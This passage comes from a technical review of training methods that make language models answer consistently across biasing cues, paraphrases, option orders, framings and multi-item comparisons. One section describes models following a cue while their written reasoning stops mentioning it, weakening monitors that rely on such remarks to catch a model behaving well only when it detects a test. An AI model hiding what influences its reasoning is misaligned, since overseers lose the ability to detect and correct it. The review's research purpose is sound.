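and reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the average of $r \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting the reward gives $-(p - p_{\text{ref}})\nabla p$, which is the direction that most quickly lowers $\tfrac{1}{2}(p - p_{\text{ref}})^2$ with the reference rate held fixed. Rate matching thus works on the squared gap between the two rates, and not on the sampling noise that also makes answers disagree. Estimating the rates from samples introduces an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows, which is one reason to draw as many as 128.

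Matching the rate of one option doesn't constrain how the model chooses among the others. If a cue favors B, for example, the model could switch from C to D without changing how often it picks B. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that computes a reward for every option and adds up the rewards, which would match the whole distribution of answers.

A bigger danger is that the model will give the same answer to every question, because the reference rate comes from the current model and can drift with it. Imran and colleagues did not expect this, because they chose the favored option at random and the neutral prompt doesn't indicate which one it is. But it happened when Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to answer with only a letter. At the learning rates Imran and colleagues had used, the model gave the same letter to nearly every question. At a learning rate about a hundredth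 as high, it stayed usable but still answered D to 54 percent of neutral questions.

Imran and colleagues' optional "anchor" reward, which ties the neutral rate to its value before training, helped. With it, Gemma chose its most frequent letter in 30 percent of its answers. The model followed held-out cues 35 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent before training and 42 percent after BCT. It still collapsed at higher learning rates.

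### Transfer from one trained cue to five others

Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on a single cue, in which the user reports having read an argument for a wrong answer. The training questions came from two collections of logic and common-sense problems, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the untrained models got only 11 to 13 percent right. Besides the trained cue, the test included five others from Chua and colleagues' set: suggested answers, irrelevant facts, planted replies, mislabeled examples and black squares.

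Both methods significantly reduced how often the trained cue switched the model to the favored answer, and BCT reduced it more. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama. On GPT-OSS, rate matching also lowered the average switch rate across the held-out cues, but BCT did not significantly change it, mainly because BCT strengthened the effect of the planted reply, the only cue that involved an earlier turn of conversation.

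It's not clear why BCT backfired there, since Chua and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both found that BCT trained on suggestions weakens the effect of planted replies. But Gupta and colleagues also found that this training made both of their models more likely to follow arguments. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the cue switched Llama-3.1-8B from the correct answer to the wrong answer the cue favored.

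| Cue | Original | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 55.5 | 35.0 | 4.2 |
| Planted earlier reply | 75.1 | 58.0 | 25.6 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 13.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Worked examples with wrong labels | 42.6 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 50.9 | 74.3 | 21.3 |
| Black squares | 28.4 | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| Average of the five held-out cues | 42.1 | 42.1 | 18.8 |

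BCT's average did not move because a large rise on arguments cancelled the reductions elsewhere. Rate matching lowered every figure, although the change for black squares is within the margin of error. On this model, rate matching was also less sensitive than the other methods to where the suggestion appeared. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, rate matching still removed 62 percent of its effect, compared with 7 percent for ACT.

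So rate matching gives the best evidence so far that training on one cue can weaken the effect of quite different ones, but there are reasons for caution. On Gemma, much of the advantage came from the preference for D, and after correcting for that, rate matching transferred about as well as BCT. Like BCT, rate matching also made the models less responsive to good advice. On questions that Llama got wrong by itself, rate matching cut how often the model followed correct suggestions from 58 to 5 percent, and wrong ones from 56 to 5 percent.

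The size of the original effect is uncertain too. Gupta and colleagues, one of whom also worked on rate matching, reran the original recipe at its middle learning rate. Before training, the cue used in training switched the model's answer on 65 percent of questions. After training, the rate was 36 and 35 percent in their two runs, compared with about 14 percent in Imran and colleagues' logs. On the held-out cues, the rate fell from 42 percent to 38 percent in one run and 31 percent in the other. Runs may vary a lot with only 16 training steps. The rerun also rounded the trained weights before testing, which weakened rate matching in Gupta and colleagues' other experiments.

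BCT may need only more varied training cues to perform comparably. When Imran and colleagues trained on mislabeled examples as well as arguments, the methods reduced switching on the remaining cues by similar amounts.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a cue has influenced the model, for instance by including a remark that the user seems sure of B. People who monitor models rely on such remarks, for example to catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. Imran and colleagues found that BCT makes these remarks rarer even when the cue still influences the model.

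On questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the favored option, some responses contained text that would make no sense without the cue. BCT substantially lowered the share of such responses on both models, for the trained cue and on average for the held-out cues. A control trained only on neutral prompts stayed close to the untrained model, so the drop came from pairing the prompts, not from fine-tuning itself.

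This follows from BCT's loss. The labels come from a prompt without the cue, so they never mention it, and the loss penalizes every token in which the model does. A model can learn not to mention the cue without learning not to follow it, and vice versa. Rate matching gives two responses the same reward if they end on the same answer, whether or not they mention the cue. Under rate matching, the share of responses that mention the cue did not fall significantly for any held-out cue, and on GPT-OSS it rose for the black squares and for the held-out average.

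Some of these switches may be sampling noise unrelated to the cue. If training removes most of the real switches, chance switches make up more of what remains, and mentions of the cue become rarer even if the model is as open as before. This may inflate the drop on the trained cue, but it doesn't explain the held-out results on GPT-OSS. There, mentions fell after BCT even though the average number of switches barely changed, and they rose after rate matching even though switches decreased.

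Rate matching lowered mentions of the trained cue on GPT-OSS, possibly because the reward discouraged them indirectly. In the example with rates of 40 and 5 percent, suppose the model mentions the cue in 60 percent of the responses that follow it and 20 percent of the others. Responses that mention the cue then earn −0.09 on average and the rest earn 0.05, although the reward does not depend on mentions. Training would discourage both following the cue and mentioning it until enough responses showed one without the other. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a reward for mentioning a cue, which would counteract this, but they did not test it.

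Their measure is also generous because it counts even oblique references to the cue. Someone who didn't know what the cue was would notice fewer of these references, both before and after training.

On-policy consistency training should create the same pressure as BCT, because its teacher also gets a prompt without the cue. If the student gives the first token of a remark about the user a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token scores 6.2, nearly twice the 3.4 for the wrong option in the earlier example. Han and colleagues did not measure how often their models mention cues. In one of their examples, the user asks gpt-oss-20b for its "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong option is right. After on-policy training, the model remarked on the request, declined to argue for the option and answered correctly. So training did not remove every mention of cues, but we can't tell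 from a response that resists the cue whether the model stays silent when it gives in.

### What the sampling costs

Imran and colleagues needed at least 2,000 questions for BCT to significantly reduce cue following, but only 64 for rate matching. With 256 responses per question, however, rate matching used 16,384 responses, four times the 4,096 examples in their BCT runs (2,048 pairs and 2,048 ordinary instructions). The gap is wider when rate matching uses as many questions as BCT. Gupta and colleagues gave both methods the same 1,213 questions, which meant about 310,000 responses for rate matching and 2,426 examples for BCT. This was practical because their models answered with a single letter, whereas a response that includes reasoning can be thousands of tokens long.

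On-policy consistency training draws fewer responses per question, but it also has to generate them throughout training. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours, while six fine-tuning runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to produce the labels. Sampling less often might save some of this time. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that refreshing the samples once per pass through the data could preserve much of the benefit of on-policy training, though its evidence is about forgetting, not resistance to cues.

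## Paraphrases, option order and gain-loss wording, where no prompt is neutral

Most of the methods covered so far take their target from a neutral prompt. Option order has no neutral version, which is probably one reason bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) barely changed the effect of option order. Gain-loss wording has no neutral version either, since a description of an outbreak has to count the people who live, the people who die or both. To train against these reversals, researchers instead build a target from the model's answers to several versions of the question, or use correct labels.

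### Average, majority or most confident version

The target can be the average of the model's probabilities across versions, the answer that most versions give, or the answer from the version where the model is most confident. Suppose a factual question has two options, of which A is correct, and a model answers five paraphrases of it:

| Probability of A under each paraphrase | Majority answer | Average | Most confident version |
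|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.90, 0.90 | B | 0.63 (A) | 0.90 (A) |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | A | 0.38 (B) | 0.05 (B) |

In the first row, the model prefers the right answer for two of the five paraphrases. Training on the majority answer, B, teaches it to answer B every time. The chance that two paraphrases get the same answer rises from 40 to 100 percent, while accuracy falls from 40 percent to zero. In the second row, the majority answer is right, and training on either of the other two targets spreads the error to more paraphrases.

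Whether taking the majority answer across five paraphrases improves accuracy on average depends on how accurate the model already is. If the model answered each paraphrase correctly 60 percent of the time, with independent errors, the majority answer would be right 68 percent of the time. With 40 percent accuracy on each paraphrase, that figure would fall to 32 percent. In practice, the model makes many of the same errors across paraphrases, so both the gain and the loss would be smaller.

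When no answer is correct, the choice of target also determines what the model will prefer. In the earlier example, the model chose the safe program with probability 0.8 in the gain frame and 0.3 in the loss frame. Averaging gives a target of 0.55, while using the more confident version gives 0.8. A majority vote is tied at one each. Adding paraphrases would break the tie, but the outcome would then depend on how many the researcher wrote in each frame. With three gain versions and two loss versions, the model would learn to pick the safe program every time.

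### From swarm distillation to Flip-Flop Consistency

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation, which in effect trains the model toward the average of its predictions across templates. The method needs several templates for the same question, but no correct answers. At each step, the model's predictions under one template become the target for its predictions under another, and no gradient passes through the target. Over the course of training, every template is used in both roles.

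Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, show why this leads to the average. Let $q_i$ be the model's answer distribution under template $i$, held fixed for the current step, $\bar q$ the average over all $K$ templates, and $p$ the distribution that training adjusts. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

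The last term doesn't contain $p$, so learning from all the templates equally is the same as learning from their average.

Nothing in this loss stops the model from giving every question the same answer. Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by training only a small adapter and by choosing when to stop with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

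$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If 95 percent of all answers are "yes", two templates would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.05.

They tested the method on T0-3B, a model already trained on many tasks, using 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and working out what a pronoun refers to. With predictions pooled across templates, accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets. On RTE, which tests the first of these tasks, it rose from 64.6 to 75.2 percent. A control in which each template learned from its own predictions reached only 64.9 percent, so almost all of the gain there came from pairing the templates. Average kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440.

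Training for agreement can spread errors. On WSC, a pronoun test, agreement rose from a kappa of 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2 to 58.3 percent. Zhou and colleagues blame the stopping rule, since accuracy had improved earlier in the run, but they needed labels to detect that improvement.

Flip-Flop Consistency uses a majority vote and then gives extra weight to the confident versions. For each question:

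1. The model scores every possible answer under each of the $V$ templates, and its top-scoring answer under each template counts as a vote.
2. If no answer gets more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.
3. Otherwise the majority answer $c^*$ becomes the label for all templates, including those that voted against it.
4. The templates that favor $c^*$ by the widest margins form a reference set $T$, and the rest form a set $S$. Training pulls the distributions in $S$ toward the average of those in $T$, and pulls the distributions in $T$ toward each other.

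The loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} -\log p_\theta(c^* \mid x_v) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(\{q_t\}_{t \in T}\big) \;+\; \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big)$$

where $x_v$ is the question under template $v$, JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\bar q_T$ is the average over the reference set, and $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $w$ are weights. The weight $w$ grows with the difference in confidence between the two sets. If every template already gives the same answer with enough confidence, they all go into $T$ and the last term disappears.

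Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 11 datasets. The table gives averages across them. Agreement is the chance that two templates get the same answer to a question, and the F1 score measures accuracy, taking into account both false positives and false negatives.

| Measure | Original | Swarm distillation | Majority label only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (%) | 66.9 | 66.5 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
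| Mean F1 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| Standard deviation of F1 across templates | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The majority label alone accounts for all of the gain in agreement and most of the gain in F1, so the more elaborate parts of the method add little. Swarm distillation did not improve agreement here, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and corrected agreement for chance.

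F1 rose most on HellaSwag, from 35.4 to 70.3. In this benchmark, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. A likely reason for the gain is that the method trains only on questions where at least three of the four templates give the same answer, and those answers are more often right. Raising weak templates to the level of a strong one wouldn't fully explain the gain, because all four had similar scores before training.

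On three datasets where the original model did badly (CB, WSC and WiC), agreement rose by 1 to 4 points, but F1 stayed flat or fell slightly. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The original model had 85 percent agreement on it but an F1 of only 11, so it was probably giving nearly every question the same answer, which a majority vote cannot correct.

The method also depends on some labels, because Hejabi and colleagues picked the version of each trained model that scored best on labeled validation questions. They didn't include a control that learns from each template's own answers, although Zhou and colleagues did, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the task.

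Two experiments tested transfer. In the first, the researchers trained separately on each of the eight datasets where the method had worked well, and tested each time on the other ten datasets. Agreement rose by 7.5 points on average. It rose in 64 of the 80 combinations, and F1 rose in 74. In the second, they trained on some templates and tested on five others. Agreement and F1 on the unseen templates generally improved, and improved further with more training templates, except for a small dip on one dataset.

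This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond memorized templates. But all the templates came from one public collection of prompts for standard classification tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained only one small model and did not test typos, deliberately misleading wording or open-ended answers.

### Training judges on both orders

Developers often use language models to judge which of two responses is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports how often four such judges changed their verdict when the two summaries swapped places. When the judges could not call a tie, the rate ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

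A judge trained on both orders and rewarded for each correct verdict can get half of the possible reward by always picking the first response. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter rule that rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders, so always picking the first response earns nothing. If a judge is right with probability $p$ in one order and $q$ in the other, and samples its verdicts independently, its expected reward is $pq$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, raising $q$ by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising $p$ by 0.1 adds only 0.04. The stricter rule therefore gives more reward for improving in the weaker order.

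They used reinforcement learning to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses in which the better one was known. The table gives percentages on two test sets, PPE Correctness (about 12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs).

| Training | PPE: verdict changes with order | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changes with order | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
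|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| One random order per pair | 36.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| Both orders, joint reward | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |

On the larger test set, adding the second order to the data did not reduce reversals, while the joint reward cut them by 8 points. This is the clearest case so far of a reward over pairs reducing reversals when separate rewards on the same prompts did not. On JudgeBench, however, most of the improvement came from the extra data.

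However, the joint reward did not make the judge more accurate in either order. On PPE, accuracy in the two orders was 59.2 and 58.4 percent with separate rewards, and 58.4 and 58.2 percent with the joint reward. It follows from these figures that the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. So the judge became more consistent in its wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones, although the reward never favored a wrong verdict.

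Whitehouse and colleagues also removed the order by training a judge to score each response separately from 0 to 10. Such a judge can't change its verdict with the order, but it can give both responses the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version tied on 9.4 percent of PPE pairs and ranked 53.8 percent correctly, more than any judge in the table. Separate scoring works when the model can score each option's quality on its own, but it is less suited to a choice that depends on comparing the options directly.

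Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward agreement separately from correctness. The model answers each multiple-choice question with the options in five different orders. Each answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, then another +1 if it matches the most common answer across all five orders and −1 if it doesn't. Training then compares each answer's total reward with the average across all five orders, not just the average for its own order.

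These rewards can cancel out. Ignoring small terms for length and format, a correct answer that most samples contradict gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer that most samples share gets −1 + 1 = 0. If the agreement reward counted double, the wrong answer would get +1 and the correct one −1. When Zheng and colleagues doubled the agreement reward on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points on all seven test sets.

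With equal weights, the paired method raised that model's average consistency across the seven test sets from 43.6 to 78.3 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each arrangement as a separate question, raised it to 74.9 percent, so practice at the task accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement in this experiment.

Zheng and colleagues also tested what happened when they changed only the options' letters or only their positions. In training, the contents of the options moved while the letters A, B, C and D stayed in order, so each option's letter and position changed together. On PreferenceBench, a set of response pairs, the trained Llama model was consistent 87.2 percent of the time in the standard test, where both changed, but only 62.8 percent when just the letters changed and 66.9 percent when just the positions changed. This looks partly as if the model memorized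 the kind of change it was trained on, rather than learning to ignore letters and positions in general. On most of the other test sets, however, consistency was about as high as in the standard test or higher. The main exception was JudgeBench when only the positions changed.

### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to choose between responses or to train a language model. If rewording a response changes its score, training can pass that sensitivity on to the language model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* by altering the items of an existing benchmark in 28 ways that should not affect which of two responses is better. The changes included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and compressed computer code.

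To make a reward model less sensitive, they added a paired term to its usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response with the known score $s$, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of that response, and $\alpha$ is a weight set to 10. The first term prevents the model from giving every response the same score. The paired term treats the two wordings alike, so no one has to decide which is neutral.

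The table shows how often the reward model preferred the better response, in percent.

| Type of item | Original items: standard training | Original items: paired loss | Altered items: standard training | Altered items: paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

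The paired loss raised accuracy on altered items by 3 to 4 points in three of the four groups. Wu and colleagues instead emphasize the drop in accuracy from original to altered items, which the paired loss reduced from 16.6 to 8.7 points on hard chat. But about half of the reduction on hard chat, and all of the reduction on safety items, comes from lower accuracy on the original items.

They argue that the original scores are inflated because a model can exploit quirks of the benchmark. In its math items, for example, the correct response always puts the answer in a box and the wrong one never does. This inflation could explain part of the lost accuracy, but not necessarily all of it.

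Training used only paraphrases, but it reduced the errors caused by quite different alterations. On hard chat items, the accuracy drop from all the other alterations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The drop from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on reasoning items it grew slightly. One possible reason is that training paraphrased only the responses, while the test also paraphrased the prompts. Another is that the paired loss makes scores less sensitive to wording in general, including some differences that matter, which would also fit the lower accuracy on original items.

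Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same scores helped less, reducing the drop on hard chat items only to 12.9 points. A separate judge model also preferred the paired reward model's results in up to 59 percent of comparisons when each reward model chose the best of 64 responses or supplied the choices for further training.

### Gain and loss wording

No study published by December 2026 appears to have trained a model directly on gain and loss versions of the same risky choice, even though the gaps Chandramouli and Gernand measured between the two wordings are among the largest reversals on record. The evidence from templates, option order and paraphrases is therefore indirect.

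Not all of the existing methods would work for gain-loss wording. With one gain version and one loss version of a question, Flip-Flop Consistency gets a majority only when both answers agree, so it would skip exactly the questions on which the model reverses. Swarm distillation would move both answers toward their average, which might leave the model almost indifferent between the options. The joint reward for judges needs a correct answer, which the disease problem doesn't have.

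The model's answer to a prompt that states both sides, such as 200 people saved and 400 dead, is a more promising training target. Zhang and colleagues found that advice depended much less on the frame when the prompt gave both probabilities. Their test set also includes a neutral wording of each question, so it could supply material for such training. BCT could treat the fuller description as the neutral prompt, though that choice would still be open to dispute because one number has to come first.

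So far, most attempts to reduce framing effects change the prompt rather than the model. *CogBias* tested instructions that tell the model to avoid bias, which raised accuracy on framing questions only from 17.7 to 24.3 percent. The same kind of instruction lowered accuracy by 21 points on questions about trading off present and future rewards. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read short cards with more information about the options. In all six models, the gap between frames was smaller with two cards than with none, but the prompt's format also changed, and most cards counted against the risky option.

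Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) designed DeFrame, the most developed procedure of this kind, to reduce social bias. It works only at inference and doesn't change the model's weights. The model first answers the question as usual. It then rewrites the question in the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer and uses them to revise its first response.

Lim and colleagues compare favorable and unfavorable descriptions of a stereotype, not gains and losses. One example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". These claims are related but not strictly equivalent, so some difference in the answers could be reasonable. Lim and colleagues measure the average bias under each framing and subtract one from the other. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the size of this difference by 92 percent on average across eight models,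 and overall bias by 93 percent. Other prompting methods reduced overall bias but sometimes widened the gap between frames.

The BBQ questions in this test leave out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that answered "unknown" every time would show no bias and no gap between frames, so the test is a poor guide to the disease problem, where the model has to choose a program. DeFrame also needs several extra steps for every question, and because it doesn't change the weights, the model returns to its old behavior without those steps.

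## From agreement between pairs to transitive preferences

A model that gives the same answer to the gain and loss versions of every choice can still have intransitive preferences. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in every frame. The paired training loss would then be zero because the answers in each pair match, but no ranking of the three options would fit those answers. The loss doesn't penalize this cycle because it compares only two versions of the same choice, while transitivity depends on how three different choices fit together.

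A cycle like this can be costly. If an agent holds C and will pay a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C, it ends up with C again and three dollars less. Economists call this a money pump.

Three options make three pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them are rankings and two are cycles. With $K$ options there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and therefore

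$$2^{K(K-1)/2}$$

patterns, of which only $K!$ are transitive. For five options that is 120 out of 1,024. A model that decided every pair by a coin flip would thus look transitive 75 percent of the time with three options and 12 percent of the time with five. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, give the number of patterns as $2^K$. That is right for three options, but for five it would be 32, which is fewer than the number of rankings.

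Cycles can also come from noise. Suppose a model has a definite ranking of three options, and each sampled answer follows that ranking with probability $p$. The two possible cycles then appear with probabilities $p^2(1-p)$ and $p(1-p)^2$, which add up to $p(1-p)$, or 16 percent for $p = 0.8$ and about 1 percent for $p = 0.99$. Training that only made the model less random would remove nearly all of these cycles without changing its ranking. Comparing the model's probabilities, or its majority answer over many samples, avoids most of this problem.

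Even a model with transitive preferences can be incoherent about risk. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This implies a condition called independence, which says that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion should not change the preference. Suppose a model prefers 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair gives a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option from the first pair, and nothing otherwise, so the two choices violate independence. The model could make these choices under every wording, and all four gambles would still fit in one transitive ranking. Many people choose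 this way too, a pattern that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais's work in 1953.

### Training signals for more than two prompts

A paired loss can be extended to triples. Let $g_{AB}$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model picks A over B. One possible penalty is

$$\big(g_{AB} + g_{BC} + g_{CA}\big)^2$$

If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with log odds of 2 each, the penalty is 36. If it instead prefers A to C with log odds of 4, then $g_{CA} = -4$ and the penalty is zero. Requiring a zero penalty is stricter than requiring transitivity, because the log odds have to add up exactly, as they do when each option has a fixed score and the log odds are the difference between two scores. A familiar weakness is that a model that is indifferent between all options also has a penalty of zero.

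Scoring each option separately is simpler. A judge that does this, like the one Whitehouse and colleagues trained, cannot produce a cycle as long as each option's score stays the same across comparisons.

Researchers can also keep the loss unchanged and take all the labels from a single ranking or utility function (a rule that assigns each option a number for how good it is). A model that learned these labels perfectly would have transitive preferences. As in bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the loss scores each prompt separately, and only the labels connect the prompts.

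### REPAIR: consistent labels from inconsistent raters

Liu and colleagues took this last route. They used three measures of consistency for models that compare items two at a time:

- Transitivity is the share of sampled sets of items, here five at a time, whose comparisons contain no cycle.
- Commutativity is the share of pairs that get the same verdict when the two items swap places.
- Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the model reverses its answer when the question asks which item is worse instead of which is better.

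Coin flips would score about 12 percent on the first measure and 50 percent on the other two.

They first tested ten models without further training and found that a high score on one measure did not guarantee a high score on the others. When comparing the coherence of summaries, Mistral-7B scored 95.1 percent for transitivity but only 59.9 for commutativity and 51.2 for negation invariance. Part of the high transitivity may be an artifact, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix queries each pair in only one order, with the item earlier in the list first. A judge that always picked the first item would reproduce the order of the list and score 100 percent for transitivity.

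Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered transitivity on this task for all ten models, and GPT-3.5's fell from 82.5 to 63.3 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to apply different standards to different comparisons. The ten were older models prompted to reason, unlike the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found were barely affected by whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss.

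Their training method, REPAIR, rewrites a set of human comparisons before the model learns from it:

1. For each item, subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of comparisons it appeared in.
2. Rank the items by this rate.
3. Replace the original comparisons with all those that the ranking implies, leaving out ties.
4. Optionally, add the negated question for every comparison.

For example, suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, C to A and A to D. The rates are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. The new data puts A above the other three, and B and C above D. REPAIR reverses the raters' preference for C over A, drops their preference for B over C, and adds two comparisons they never made, B over D and C over D. Without D, the other three items would tie and no data would be left, so the method can resolve a cycle only by using comparisons outside it. It also cannot determine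 whether the preference it reversed was the mistaken one.

The main experiment used 14,800 human comparisons of summaries. These were already 98.4 percent transitive, so Liu and colleagues flipped a random 10 percent of the labels, which lowered transitivity to 87.6 percent. REPAIR turned the noisy set into 30,900 comparisons, or 61,800 with the negated questions. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set and tested it on 200 new examples.

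| Training data | Agreement with human raters | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR with negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

About three quarters of the gain in transitivity came from ordinary training on the noisy labels, and REPAIR added 3.5 points. The proportions were similar for ranking documents by relevance, where REPAIR added 4.6 points. The extra data doesn't explain the improvement, since REPAIR still added 3.9 points on summaries when Liu and colleagues cut its data to the size of the noisy set. The gain in commutativity is less certain, because the measure can vary by far more than the 2.8 points that REPAIR added in the table. The model trained on noisy labels scored 88.4 percent in the table but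 79.6 percent in the comparison with equal amounts of data.

None of the improvement extended to negated questions. After training on fully consistent answers to "which is better?", the model still failed to reverse its answer to "which is worse?" in 39 percent of comparisons, slightly more often than before training. Only training on the negated questions fixed this, and it lowered each of the other two measures by less than a point. On the document task, negation invariance likewise stayed near 63 percent until training on the negated questions raised it to 85.5 percent. This looks like memorized invariance at the level of logical relations, where the model learns the relations in its training data but not the one left out.

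Commutativity is a partial exception, since it rose by 18 points after training on the noisy labels, which didn't include any pair in both orders. A model that learns to tell good summaries from bad ones can rely less on their position, so some consistency comes from doing the task better.

The extra transitivity had a modest practical benefit. Sorting algorithms save time by assuming transitivity, so once A beats B and B beats C, they don't need to compare A with C. When Liu and colleagues used the trained models to sort documents this way, the correlation with the reference ranking was 0.61 after REPAIR and 0.58 after training on noisy labels. They tested REPAIR on only one model, with artificial noise made by randomly flipping labels. Real raters' errors are probably less random, and a ranking built from systematic errors would be wrong despite being consistent.

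### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

Probabilities obey stricter relations than preferences do, which makes forecasting a useful test of whether consistency spreads. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten checks on a model's forecasts of real events. The simplest are that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and that paraphrases of a question get the same probability. Others connect three or more forecasts. The conditional check, for instance, requires

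$$F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \text{ and } Q)$$

where $F$ is the model's forecast. A check called expected evidence requires the forecast for $P$ to equal the average of the forecasts given $Q$ and given not-$Q$, weighted by how likely $Q$ is.

To compare violations across checks, they treat each forecast as a price at which the model would take bets. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee, whatever happens. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the measure is

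$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big)$$

This measure is zero when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.1, but those forecasts give 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors more heavily near certainty.

The same calculation corrects the forecasts, changing 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that applies this correction each time it answers. It writes a related question, such as the negation, gets the model's forecasts for both questions, and returns the corrected forecast for the original. The correction happens at inference, so the model's weights don't change. Paleka and colleagues mention training a model to minimize the violations only as future work.

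They tried the correction on GPT-4o-mini with three of the checks. The table shows the average violation after four rounds of each correction. It also gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts. Lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
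| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

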